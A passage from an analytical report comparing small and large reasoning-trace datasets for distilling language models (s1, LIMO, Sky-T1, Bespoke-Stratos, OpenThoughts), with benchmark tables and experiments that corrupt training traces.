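Sampling many answers from the original model and taking the most common one did not draw out this hidden ability as well as training did. When Muennighoff and colleagues did this with up to 64 answers per question from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model was still less accurate than s1-32B. Similarly, voting raised GPT-4o's score by only 4 points in DeepSeek's test.

This does not prove that the ability was absent. A model that reaches the right answer in 10 of 64 attempts loses the vote if one wrong answer turns up 11 times. Pass@64 would count that problem as solved, so it would better test what the original model could occasionally do. Hariri and colleagues also warn against placing voting and longer reasoning on a single "budget" scale, because the two methods use computation differently and fail differently.

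Methods for getting more out of a published model can be combined. Muennighoff and colleagues had s1-32B generate 16 solutions in parallel, using a separate scoring model to guide the search, and this scaled better than lengthening a single trace.

### How much the choice of examples mattered

Muennighoff and colleagues tested their selection by training the same model on other sets from the same pool. All the scores below use the 30,000-token cap.

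| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K, the chosen thousand | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

s1 also tested training on the thousand longest traces. The resulting model scored 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, slightly better than with s1K, but a lower 90.4% on MATH-500. On AIME, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 37 points worse than s1K to no difference.

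Every set raised MATH-500 from 84% to above 90%, so almost any thousand traces will produce that gain. On AIME, however, the thousand examples chosen only for variety left the score at 26.7%, the same as before training. The confidence interval for that set's gap behind s1K was 10 to 40 points. This counts against the view that the traces only activate an ability the model already has. If the student needed only examples of the format, the choice of traces should matter little. The result is still compatible with a weaker version of the view, in which the student needs examples of sustained work on hard problems before it will use that ability.

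Training on the full pool took 394 GPU-hours, compared with 7 for s1K, and brought no clear benefit. But the comparison used only 30 AIME problems, so the full pool could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better than s1K. The full pool also contained many questions that the student could already answer, so the comparison tested the effect of adding easier examples as well as more examples.

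### The same questions with a different teacher

A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues released s1.1. They kept the thousand questions and the training procedure but replaced Gemini's traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1. Claude graded 63.0% of the new traces as correct.

| Test, without budget forcing | s1 (Gemini traces) | s1.1 (R1 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
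| AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| MATH-500 | 92.6 | 94.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.6 | 60.6 |

The 2025 exam took place after the release of s1, so neither model's training questions could have come from it. Using the new teacher's traces raised the score on that exam from 8 problems to 15, without adding any training questions. Traces from Claude 3.7, another capable model, worked less well than R1's, so the teacher's strength does not fully explain the gain. The researchers did not publish the scores for Claude's traces.

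Budget forcing also became less useful. Appending "Wait" had raised s1's score on AIME 2025 from 26.7% to 36.7%, but it didn't improve s1.1's score on either year's exam. It still added 3 points on GPQA Diamond. R1's traces may have already taught the student to recheck its work on contest problems, so the reminder didn't help there.

### LIMO

Ye and colleagues filtered their questions even more strictly. They began with tens of millions of mathematics problems and removed any that a small Alibaba mathematics model solved within four attempts. They then had DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B, a good reasoning model, try each remaining problem 32 times, and kept the 2,125 problems it solved one to three times.

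Three models wrote solutions: R1, the distilled Qwen-32B, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The researchers scored each solution with a simple formula that gave 30% of the weight to length, 20% to words such as "check" and "verify", 25% to tentative words such as "perhaps", and 25% to connectives such as "therefore". They took the highest-scoring solution to each problem, then kept the top 800. They trained on this set for 15 epochs.

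The 800-example dataset is the project's second version. According to GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code repository, the group released it in July 2025 with a revised paper and an improved model. The original dataset, from February, had 817 examples, and the model trained on it scored 44.6% on AIME 2025. Muennighoff and colleagues report that this earlier model scored 56.3% on AIME 2024, 7 points below the new one. The scores here therefore reflect several more months of work and newer teachers.

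Ye and colleagues tested the revised model on ten sets of problems. They also trained the same starting model on OpenThoughts-114k, a public set of 114,000 examples with solutions by R1.

| Test | Content | Before | LIMO | OpenThoughts-114k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | US contest | 16.5 | 63.3 | 50.2 |
| MATH-500 | Contest problems | 79.4 | 95.6 | 80.6 |
| AMC23 | US contest | 64.0 | 96.3 | 80.5 |
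| OlympiadBench | Olympiad problems | 45.3 | 67.6 | 56.3 |
| CHMath | Chinese school contest | 27.3 | 84.2 | 74.1 |
| Gaokao | Chinese college entrance exam | 72.1 | 91.1 | 63.2 |
| Kaoyan | Chinese graduate entrance exams | 48.2 | 83.9 | 54.7 |
| GradeSchool | Elementary mathematics | 56.7 | 76.2 | 39.0 |
| Minerva | Undergraduate science and mathematics | 41.2 | 52.2 | 41.1 |
| GPQA | Doctoral-level science | 48.0 | 70.7 | 42.9 |
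| Average | | 49.9 | 78.1 | 58.3 |

The average gain is 28 points. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 45.8 points, but that figure matches the gap between LIMO and another comparison model, which the group trained on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a collection of problems with shorter solutions. That training lowered the model's average to 32.3%, below where it started. The comparison shows that training on many short solutions can do harm, but it exaggerates what LIMO's 800 examples added.

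Ye and colleagues call the last seven tests out-of-domain. Most are still mathematics, and the original pool included Chinese school and university exercises, so the Chinese exams were more familiar than the label implies. GPQA, which tests science, is clearly out-of-domain, and the model gained 23 points on it after training on mathematics alone. DeepSeek's student, trained from the same base, reached only 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. This weakens the idea that a shortage of science examples limited DeepSeek's students.

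The size of the GPQA gain is less certain. Ye and colleagues report a GPQA score of 65.1% for QwQ-32B-Preview, while Muennighoff and colleagues list 54.5% for the same model. The two groups' scores are therefore not directly comparable, and LIMO's 70.7% may partly reflect how Ye and colleagues ran the test.

The OpenThoughts-114k results also look too low. Training on this larger set raised the MATH-500 score by about 1 point and lowered the GPQA score, while a thousand random traces in the s1 experiments raised MATH-500 by more than 6 points. The researchers attribute this to unfocused problem selection, but a problem with the training or scoring of that run may have lowered its scores.

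LIMO improved with more examples. The group trained on the 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 problems with the best solutions. Scores on AIME rose from 57.5% with 400 problems to 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000. Scores on MATH-500 rose only from 94.8% to 95.8%, because they had little room to improve. Ye and colleagues describe the results as an early plateau, which is fair for MATH-500 but less so for AIME.

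Using harder questions helped more than adding questions. In a separate experiment with R1 as the teacher, a student trained on 500 AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points higher than one trained on 500 easy problems.

### Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos

Two other projects used about 17,000 traces each. One was *Sky-T1*, which NovaSky, a team at Berkeley, trained on traces from QwQ and released in the second week of January 2025, before R1 came out. The team discarded traces with wrong answers and had a small OpenAI model rewrite the rest in a tidier format. Training took 19 hours on eight H100 chips and cost about $450, excluding the cost of generating the traces.

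The model's score rose from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024, from 76.2% to 82.4% on MATH-500, and from 45.5% to 56.8% on GPQA Diamond. Unlike s1 and LIMO, the project also tested programming. The model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 40.8% to 56.8% on medium problems and from 9.8% to 17.9% on hard ones.

In an early trial, a model trained on only 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems already scored 43.3% on AIME. Adding programming traces lowered the score to 36.7%, and NovaSky recovered the loss only by adding harder problems in both subjects. Most of the 17,000 examples therefore went towards making the model good at code without making it worse at mathematics.

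Later that month Bespoke Labs, which sells tools for producing training data, repeated the recipe with R1 as the teacher, generating the traces in an hour and a half. Its 32-billion-parameter model, *Bespoke-Stratos*, scored 63.3% on AIME, 20 points above Sky-T1, and 93.0% on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond it gained only 1 point over Sky-T1. Sky-T1's checker for mathematics answers often rejected correct ones, so Bespoke Labs used a better checker, which raised the share of solutions it kept from 25% to 73%. The change of teacher therefore may not explain the whole gain, but the result is consistent with the improvement from s1 to s1.1.

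Smaller students gained much less. NovaSky saw only modest improvements in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and found that small models often repeated themselves. Bespoke Labs raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 20.0% on AIME. DeepSeek's student of that size scored 43.3% in Bespoke Labs' own test, though it started from a model specialised in mathematics. With LIMO's 800 examples, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 2.5%.

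### Are a thousand examples enough?

The table compares the small datasets with DeepSeek's. All six student models are built on Qwen2.5-32B, and each developer reported its own scores, measured without budget forcing.

| Dataset | Examples | Main teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | R1 | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
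| LIMO | 800 | R1 and two others | 63.3 | 95.6 | 70.7 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | Intermediate R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

On MATH-500, training on a thousand good traces worked as well as training on 800,000. On GPQA it came close, or did better if LIMO's score holds up. It may have matched DeepSeek's results on new contest problems too, since Muennighoff and colleagues list s1.1 at 50.0% on AIME 2025 and DeepSeek's student at 49.6%.

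The small sets compare less well on AIME 2024, where the models trained on them all scored at least 9 points below the score DeepSeek reported for its student. Bespoke Labs measured the same student at 66.7%, so DeepSeek's lead is less certain than its reported score suggests. The gap is clearer in programming. In Bespoke Labs' tests, Bespoke-Stratos scored 26.2% on hard LiveCodeBench problems and DeepSeek's student scored 38.2%, although the two were nearly level on medium problems. Neither s1 nor LIMO included a programming test, so their results cannot show that a thousand examples are enough for code. Small student models are another exception to the claim that a thousand examples are enough, and gains from far larger datasets, such as the later OpenThoughts sets, also count against it as a general claim.

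These models also depended on much more than the examples they were trained on. The traces for s1's full pool averaged 3,600 tokens each and came to about 210 million tokens, of which the researchers kept 4.7 million, or roughly 2%. They needed the other traces to decide which ones to keep. LIMO depended on far more prior work, because the model that measured the difficulty of its questions and wrote some of its solutions had itself been trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. The teachers had also gone through large-scale training.

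The largest contribution not counted in the thousand or so examples is the student model's own pretraining. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve about 80% of MATH-500 before either group trained it. An older Alibaba model of the same size scored only 9.2% on AIME after training on the same LIMO examples. Ye and colleagues claim that a few examples are enough only when pretraining has already supplied the knowledge.

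These hidden costs matter less to a developer deciding whether to publish a model, because all four projects released their data. Anyone can train a model on the selected traces without paying again for the pool, the teacher or the filtering. Training on s1K takes a few GPU-hours. In a subject with no published set, someone would first have to find thousands of hard questions, a teacher model that will answer them and a way to recognise good answers.

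## Experiments with up to a million traces: OpenThoughts

Small student models gained little from small datasets, and neither s1 nor LIMO included a programming test. OpenThoughts, a project by Bespoke Labs and researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, the University of Washington and a dozen other institutions, provides much better evidence on small models and programming. Its main student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is less than a quarter the size of the model that s1 and LIMO used. The researchers trained it on datasets of 316 to 1.2 million traces and tested it on mathematics, code and science.

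### From 17,000 traces to 1.2 million

The project grew out of the 17,000-trace Bespoke-Stratos dataset. For the next dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, the team put 173,000 questions to R1 and kept about 114,000 of the responses. Code had to pass test cases, and a language model compared mathematics answers with reference solutions, but nobody checked the science answers. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on this set took 2,880 GPU-hours, about 400 times as many as s1-32B needed. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* describes the gap between this student and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B as almost closed.

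To build OpenThoughts2-1M, the team tested 26 sources of questions, drew on the best, and added about 600,000 verified mathematics examples from OpenR1, another public project. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) reports that OpenThinker2-32B, trained on this dataset, was the first model trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's student model on standard tests. It scored 6 points higher than DeepSeek's student on AIME 2025. DeepSeek never published its 800,000 examples, but outsiders had built a public replacement within a few months.

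The third dataset, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, is the product of more than 1,000 controlled experiments. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter student did after training on each dataset.

| Model | Traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
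| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

In these tests, training on the 17,000 Stratos traces did not improve the student's AIME 2024 score and made the student worse at code, although Bespoke Labs' own tests had shown a gain on AIME.

### How the experiments worked

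Each experiment changed only one step in building the dataset. The team produced 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests: three in mathematics, three in code and two in science. R1 wrote the traces except in experiments that varied the teacher. Generating its answers for one dataset cost about $300. The best version of each step then became the starting point for experiments on the next.

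The researchers usually trained on one subject at a time but tested on all three. They removed any training question that closely resembled a test question or shared 13 consecutive tokens with one. In a trial with 3,092 planted test questions, many of them reworded, this filter missed 12.

The team held back four more tests, including AIME 2025, until the experiments were over, to guard against choosing options that had scored well by chance. The standard errors Guha and colleagues publish, usually about half a point on the eight-test average, come from testing a model repeatedly. They don't include variation between training runs, so differences of a point or so mean little.

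### Where the questions came from

The team compared 27 sources of code questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. Before training, the student model averaged 31.2% across eight tests. Training on R1's answers to questions from the best code source, a forum where programmers compete to write the shortest program, raised its average to 38.8%. Training on R1's answers to the worst code source, a set of questions about database queries, lowered it to 21.6%.

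Science traces had a similar side effect. Eleven of the 14 science sources lowered the overall average, although nearly all raised the science scores. The losses were mainly in code, where the student averaged 17.3% before training on the traces and every science-trained student scored 12% or less. Formatting may explain some of the drop, because the testing software counts code as wrong unless it is inside a marked block.

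Questions written by people were no better than questions written by a language model. In mathematics, the best source of human-written questions, NuminaMath, gave a mathematics average of 58.5%, and the best source of model-written questions, OpenMath-2-Math, gave 58.8%.

### Mixing and filtering the questions

Adding more sources generally lowered the average score. With the total fixed at 31,600 examples, the two best code sources gave an overall average of 41.3%, and the best sixteen gave 36.4%. In mathematics, a single source gave 37.6% and sixteen gave 33.8%. Guha and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than diversity. But each source they added ranked lower than those already in the mix, so the experiment cannot show how diversity would affect scores among equally good sources.

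The team then picked the best questions within each source. For code, a small OpenAI model rated every question for difficulty, and the team kept those it rated hardest. For mathematics and science, an OpenAI model answered each question, and the team kept the questions with the longest answers, taking length as a sign of difficulty.

| Subject of the questions | Overall average, random choice | Overall average, best filter | Average in that subject, random choice | Average in that subject, best filter |
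|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35.2 | 41.9 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
| Code | 39.7 | 43.0 | 28.6 | 27.7 |
| Science | 33.8 | 35.9 | 44.6 | 50.9 |

Training on harder mathematics questions raised the student's mathematics score by about 9 points, which agrees with what s1 and LIMO found. Training on harder code questions raised its overall score by 3 points, but that gain came from the mathematics and science tests, and the student did not get better at code.

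These filters are also sensitive to the choice of model. When the team used a different small OpenAI model to select the mathematics questions by answer length, the student's overall average fell to 6.8%.

### Sixteen answers to one question

A teacher can answer the same question many times and reason differently each time, so good questions run out sooner than answers. The team compared one, four and sixteen answers per question, again keeping the total at 31,600 answers, so a dataset with sixteen answers per question contains only about 2,000 different questions.

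The loss of variety made surprisingly little difference. In science, after removing exact duplicates, the team got 36.2% with sixteen answers per question and 35.0% with one. In code, where it got better results without removing duplicates, the figures were 41.3% and 39.8%. In mathematics, one answer did better than sixteen, with 41.7% against 40.1%, according to the full tables in the conference submission of *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*.

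So repeated sampling helped by making a much larger dataset possible, but it did not clearly improve a dataset of a given size. The 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts3 come from only about 75,000 questions, each with sixteen answers.

### Keeping the wrong answers

To test whether training on wrong answers does harm, the team generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. The fair comparison is with training on 31,600 answers chosen at random. All figures below are overall averages.

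| Answers used for training | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31,600 at random | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| 31,600 that a GPT model judged correct | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| 31,600 that agreed with the majority | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| 31,600 from the best other filter | 41.1 | 42.3 | 37.5 |
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |

Checking for correctness gave no consistent benefit. Some other filters beat random selection, such as one that kept code answers resembling R1's answers to contest problems. But none was clearly better than training on all the answers, so the team stopped filtering them. The last row has twice as many examples as the others, so the comparison shows that discarding half the answers after generating them gains nothing.

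The finding may not extend to larger students. The team also trained two sizes of model on the first OpenThoughts dataset, with and without the responses that had failed the check. Including those responses raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average from 41.9% to 45.0%, but lowered the 32-billion-parameter student's from 64.5% to 62.1%. The unfiltered set is about 50% larger, so the smaller student may have benefited from the extra examples despite the errors. For the larger student, the harm from the errors apparently outweighed the benefit of the extra examples.

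The lack of a reliable answer key is less of a barrier than the early projects assumed. In a separate experiment, Guha and colleagues had R1 classify 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions as liberal, conservative or neither, five times each. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the traces.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untreated | 27.1 |
| R1, the teacher | 73.9 |
| Student, traces that agreed with R1's majority answer | 81.9 |
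| Student, traces that agreed with expert labels | 82.8 |

The student scored 8 points higher than its teacher without any expert labels. It may have gained by learning R1's majority answers, which are more reliable than R1's single attempts. Three-way classification is much easier to learn than open-ended work, and the model scored below chance before training, so some of the gain may come from learning what the task requires. Still, the gain came in a subject outside the usual exam topics and took only 10,000 responses from the teacher.

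### Which model teaches best

For the last step, the team compared R1 as a teacher with Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Training on QwQ's traces gave the best overall average in every subject, although R1 itself scores higher than QwQ across the project's twelve tests, 65.3% to 64.2%. Guha and colleagues present this as a case of a weaker model being the better teacher.

Splitting the scores by subject makes the result less paradoxical. The table averages each teacher's own scores on the tests the team used for the student.

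| Subject | R1 itself | QwQ itself | Student after R1's traces | Student after QwQ's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.1 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Code | 58.8 | 59.9 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Science | 83.0 | 67.5 | 49.0 | 48.0 |

QwQ was slightly stronger than R1 in mathematics and code, the two subjects in which its traces worked better. In science, R1 was 15 points stronger, but the student trained on its traces scored only a point higher. The size of QwQ's advantage as a teacher is also uncertain, because the full tables in the submitted version of *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* give lower figures for R1's students, 62.5% in mathematics and 19.2% in code.

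Phi is better evidence that a high-scoring model can be a poor teacher. It averaged 85.4% on the mathematics tests, close to the other two teachers, but the student trained on its mathematics traces reached only 49.0%, less than 3 points above its starting score. Phi also did badly on the code tests because it often left out the marker that the testing software looks for, but that cannot explain the mathematics result. The team sampled all three teachers with the same settings, which may have suited Phi less well.

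Claude 3.7, whose traces had given disappointing results in the s1 project, is another example. Guha and colleagues report that a student trained on Claude's traces for s1's thousand questions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 51.5% on GPQA Diamond, while one trained on R1's traces scored 56.7% and 63.6%. Yet Claude itself scores about 76% on GPQA Diamond, slightly more than R1.

The experiments don't establish what makes a good teacher. QwQ and the student are both Alibaba models, so QwQ's traces may be closer to text the student was already likely to generate. Length may matter too. Traces in a sample of the final dataset, which QwQ wrote, average 11,600 tokens, more than twice the average in DeepSeek's set. A developer cannot rank possible teachers by their test scores alone, and a new model that is no stronger than today's could still produce better traces.

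### OpenThinker3-7B

The final dataset contains 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. QwQ took 22,000 GPU-hours to write the traces, and training the student, with SFT and no RL, took another 25,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, together they would cost about $94,000, not counting the earlier experiments.

| Test | Untreated | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 69.0 |
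| AIME 2025 (held back) | 8.0 | 53.3 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (held back) | 2.0 | 42.7 |
| MATH-500 | 70.8 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 | 36.2 | 64.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, 2024–25 (held back) | 16.3 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 53.7 |
| JEEBench | 33.9 | 72.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (held back) | 12.7 | 10.2 |

HMMT is a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and JEEBench contains questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Both 2025 contests took place after Alibaba released the student model. Gains on them were above 40 points, almost as large as on AIME 2024.

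Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions from specialists in many fields, and the team used 512 of the multiple-choice ones. The student did slightly worse on them after training. Many of these questions depend on obscure knowledge.

Part of the 29-point gain on GPQA may come from learning to present an answer in the expected form, because the score before training, 24.6%, is no better than guessing. The comparison with DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-7B is also too favourable. Guha and colleagues claim a lead of 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond, based on a score of 33.2% for DeepSeek's model. But DeepSeek reported 49.1%, and another table in Guha and colleagues' paper gives 48.8%. Either score would cut the lead to about 5 points.

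The new abilities are also uneven. The team tested distilled models on simple word problems, changing details of the wording but keeping the structure the same. OpenThinker-32B answered almost every attempt correctly on two versions of one problem and almost none on another version. OpenThinker3-7B was less accurate overall, and its accuracy also varied between versions. Both were still far better at such problems than much larger models without reasoning training.

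### Score against number of traces

The next table follows one student and one recipe as the dataset grows. The smaller sets are samples of the full one.

| Traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| 12,000 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 89.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

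Scores on MATH-500 had flattened by 100,000 traces, and scores on GPQA Diamond nearly had. AIME 2024 scores were still rising, but more slowly. They rose about 22 points per tenfold increase in traces between 12,000 and 100,000, and about 14 points per tenfold increase after that. Code scores showed no sign of flattening, since almost three quarters of their gain came after the first 100,000 traces.

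All the code scores dipped slightly at around 100,000 traces, which makes the jump that follows look steeper than the underlying trend. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy fell only on easy problems and kept improving on medium and hard ones. Retraining and retesting did not fully explain irregularities like this. The team also changed the learning rate and batch size for the larger sets, so differences in scores may not be due to the number of traces alone.

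Size matters much less than the recipe on some tests. Guha and colleagues trained the same student on two other large public datasets.

| Dataset | Traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (2024–25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 1.4 million | 28.3 | 28.7 | 48.3 | 40.3 |
| Nemotron Nano | 1 million | 55.0 | 41.3 | 52.9 | 42.2 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 51.7 |

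The student scored lower on AIME 2024 when trained on AM's 1.4 million traces than when trained on 12,000 from OpenThoughts3. Training on those 12,000 also gave higher scores than training on all of OpenThoughts-114K on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. When scores level off as traces are added, the plateau therefore shows the limit of that dataset, and a better dataset can give higher scores even with fewer traces.

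Some of the recipe's improvement came from covering every subject. Training on code alone could raise GPQA scores a good deal, but the gain depended on the dataset. Students trained on two code datasets scored 47.3% and 36.7%. When the team added the same science examples to each dataset, both students scored 52.7%. Training on another subject thus helps most when the student has no examples from the tested subject, as with LIMO, which improved in science after training only on mathematics.

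### NVIDIA's datasets and data for agents

NVIDIA released two large datasets in April 2025. Moshkov and colleagues built OpenMathReasoning from about 540,000 problems, mostly from online mathematics forums, with 3.2 million long solutions. OpenCodeReasoning, by Ahmad and colleagues, has 735,255 solutions to 28,319 programming problems, or about 26 each. Both teams had dealt with a shortage of questions as OpenThoughts did, by collecting several solutions to each question. Ahmad and colleagues found that discarding code that failed its tests lowered their students' scores, so they chose to keep a wider range of problems instead. Of the 27 question sources OpenThoughts tried, OpenCodeReasoning gave the highest average code score.

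NVIDIA's Nano model, which was trained on this kind of data, extends the curve for a different student model. Guha and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Nano was built from, on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 traces and compared the result with Nano on the same tests.

| Llama 3.1 8B after | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 4.7 | 0.3 | 25.8 | 13.1 |
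| 100,000 OpenThoughts3 traces | 37.0 | 30.3 | 45.1 | 44.4 |
| NVIDIA's full training (3.9 million traces) | 62.0 | 48.0 | 52.9 | 68.0 |

The last row uses a different dataset and includes some later training, though that training added little to Nano's reasoning scores. The pattern is similar to Qwen's. Most of the science gain comes within the first 100,000 traces, while contest mathematics and code keep improving well beyond that.

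In December 2025 the OpenThoughts team released OpenThoughts-Agent, a dataset for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. The team trained a newer student, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on tasks such as repairing real software, so the results cannot be compared directly with these curves.

### The first thousand traces and the rest

Results from OpenThoughts support the suspicion that something went wrong in the run Ye and colleagues used to compare LIMO's 800 examples with the 114,000 in OpenThoughts-114K. On the three mathematics tests that both groups used (AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC23), LIMO averaged 85.1% and the student Ye and colleagues trained on OpenThoughts-114K averaged 70.4%. Guha and colleagues report an average of 83.7% for OpenThinker-32B, which was trained from the same starting model on the same dataset. The two groups' test settings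 differ, so the remaining gap of about a point between LIMO and OpenThinker-32B isn't evidence that either is better.

For the 32-billion-parameter student, 800 carefully chosen examples worked about as well for mathematics as 114,000 chosen much less selectively. The choice of examples affects how many are needed to achieve the gain. In the s1 experiments, training on the 1,000 chosen examples gave most of the full pool's gain on AIME 2024, while training on 1,000 random examples gave little more than a third of it.

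The 7-billion-parameter student needed far more traces. On AIME 2024, 12,000 traces gave only 35% of the gain from 1.2 million, so the first thousand is unlikely to have given more. With 12,000 traces, the student made about 70% of the full gain on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, but only 16% on LiveCodeBench. Guha and colleagues also trained this student on the LIMO and s1.1 sets, and both did worse than OpenThoughts3 samples of similar size.

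The two models began within 2 points of each other on AIME 2024, so their starting scores did not predict this difference. The larger model reached its score with LIMO's 800 examples, and the smaller one passed that score only with hundreds of thousands of examples.

A developer who runs a trial with a thousand well-chosen traces before release could therefore see most of the available gain in mathematics for a 32-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the developer would miss most of that gain, and at either size would probably miss much of the gain in programming.

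## Experiments that change the traces or the student

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached its contest score with 800 traces, while a 7-billion-parameter one needed hundreds of thousands. Such differences raise the question of what a student learns from a trace. Several groups have studied this by changing the traces or the student while keeping the rest of the training the same.

### Corrupting the content

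Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), the group behind Sky-T1, ran the best-known of these experiments in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They started with 4,618 mathematics traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on damaged versions of this set and compared each resulting model with one trained on the intact traces. In one run, they instead used an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers.

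| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Intact | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 36.7 | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 33.3 | 63.0 |

The four tests are AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC23 and OlympiadBench. The paper gives the untrained model's average as 56.7, but the four scores it lists average 54.2.

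Intact traces added 12 points to the average, and traces with wrong answers added 9. Li, Cao and colleagues describe the effect of wrong answers as minimal. That is fair for the average, although they still reduced the gain by about a quarter. On AIME the loss was three problems, too few to measure the harm precisely.

Training also still worked when 70% of the digits in the traces were random, so that a line might read "1+1=3". This is probably because the training loss teaches the student how often each digit appears, and the correct digit was still the most common. If the software replaces 70% of digits with a random digit from 0 to 9, the correct digit appears 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the rest), and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. When the software replaces every digit, all ten are equally likely and the student learns to write random digits. This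 would explain why the average fell from 62.0% to 2.7% instead of declining gradually.

Removing "wait" and similar words from the traces lowered the student's score by about 3 points. These words often mark the start of a recheck, but the student evidently learned to recheck its work without them.

### Breaking the order of the steps

Li, Cao and colleagues then disrupted the sequence of steps without editing the steps themselves. They had a Llama model split each trace into steps at each backtrack, self-check or change of direction. They then shuffled some of the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems, but kept the written-out solution at the end intact.

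| Share of steps affected | Shuffled | Deleted | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 62.3 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| 67% | 57.2 | 53.5 | 52.0 |
| 100% | 56.1 | 49.5 | 44.5 |

Averaged over the same four tests, the untrained model scored 54.2% and the student trained on intact traces scored 66.3%. Damaging a third of the steps lowered the score no more than corrupting digits did. Damaging two thirds removed most or all of the gain, and replacing every step left the student 10 points worse than before training.

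The students' responses show how this happened. Students trained on fully shuffled traces began over 92% of their responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on traces with replaced steps would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". The student trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted used 45 times as many reasoning keywords as the untrained model and wrote nine times as much, but was no more accurate. Long answers with many reasoning keywords are therefore poor evidence that a distillation has worked.

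Deleting every step left only the tidy solutions, and the model trained on them scored below the untrained model. In a separate run, training on short textbook-style solutions also lowered the MATH-500 score, from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training on the long traces raised it to 89.2%.

The experiment shows that a student can learn to reason from traces full of local errors, provided that most steps still follow from the ones before. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's subtitle that structure matters and content does not. The run with every digit corrupted did worst of all, even though its structure was untouched. The two kinds of damage also have no common scale, so there is no way to tell whether randomising 70% of the digits is a milder change than shuffling 67% of the steps.

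### Wrong answers and easy questions

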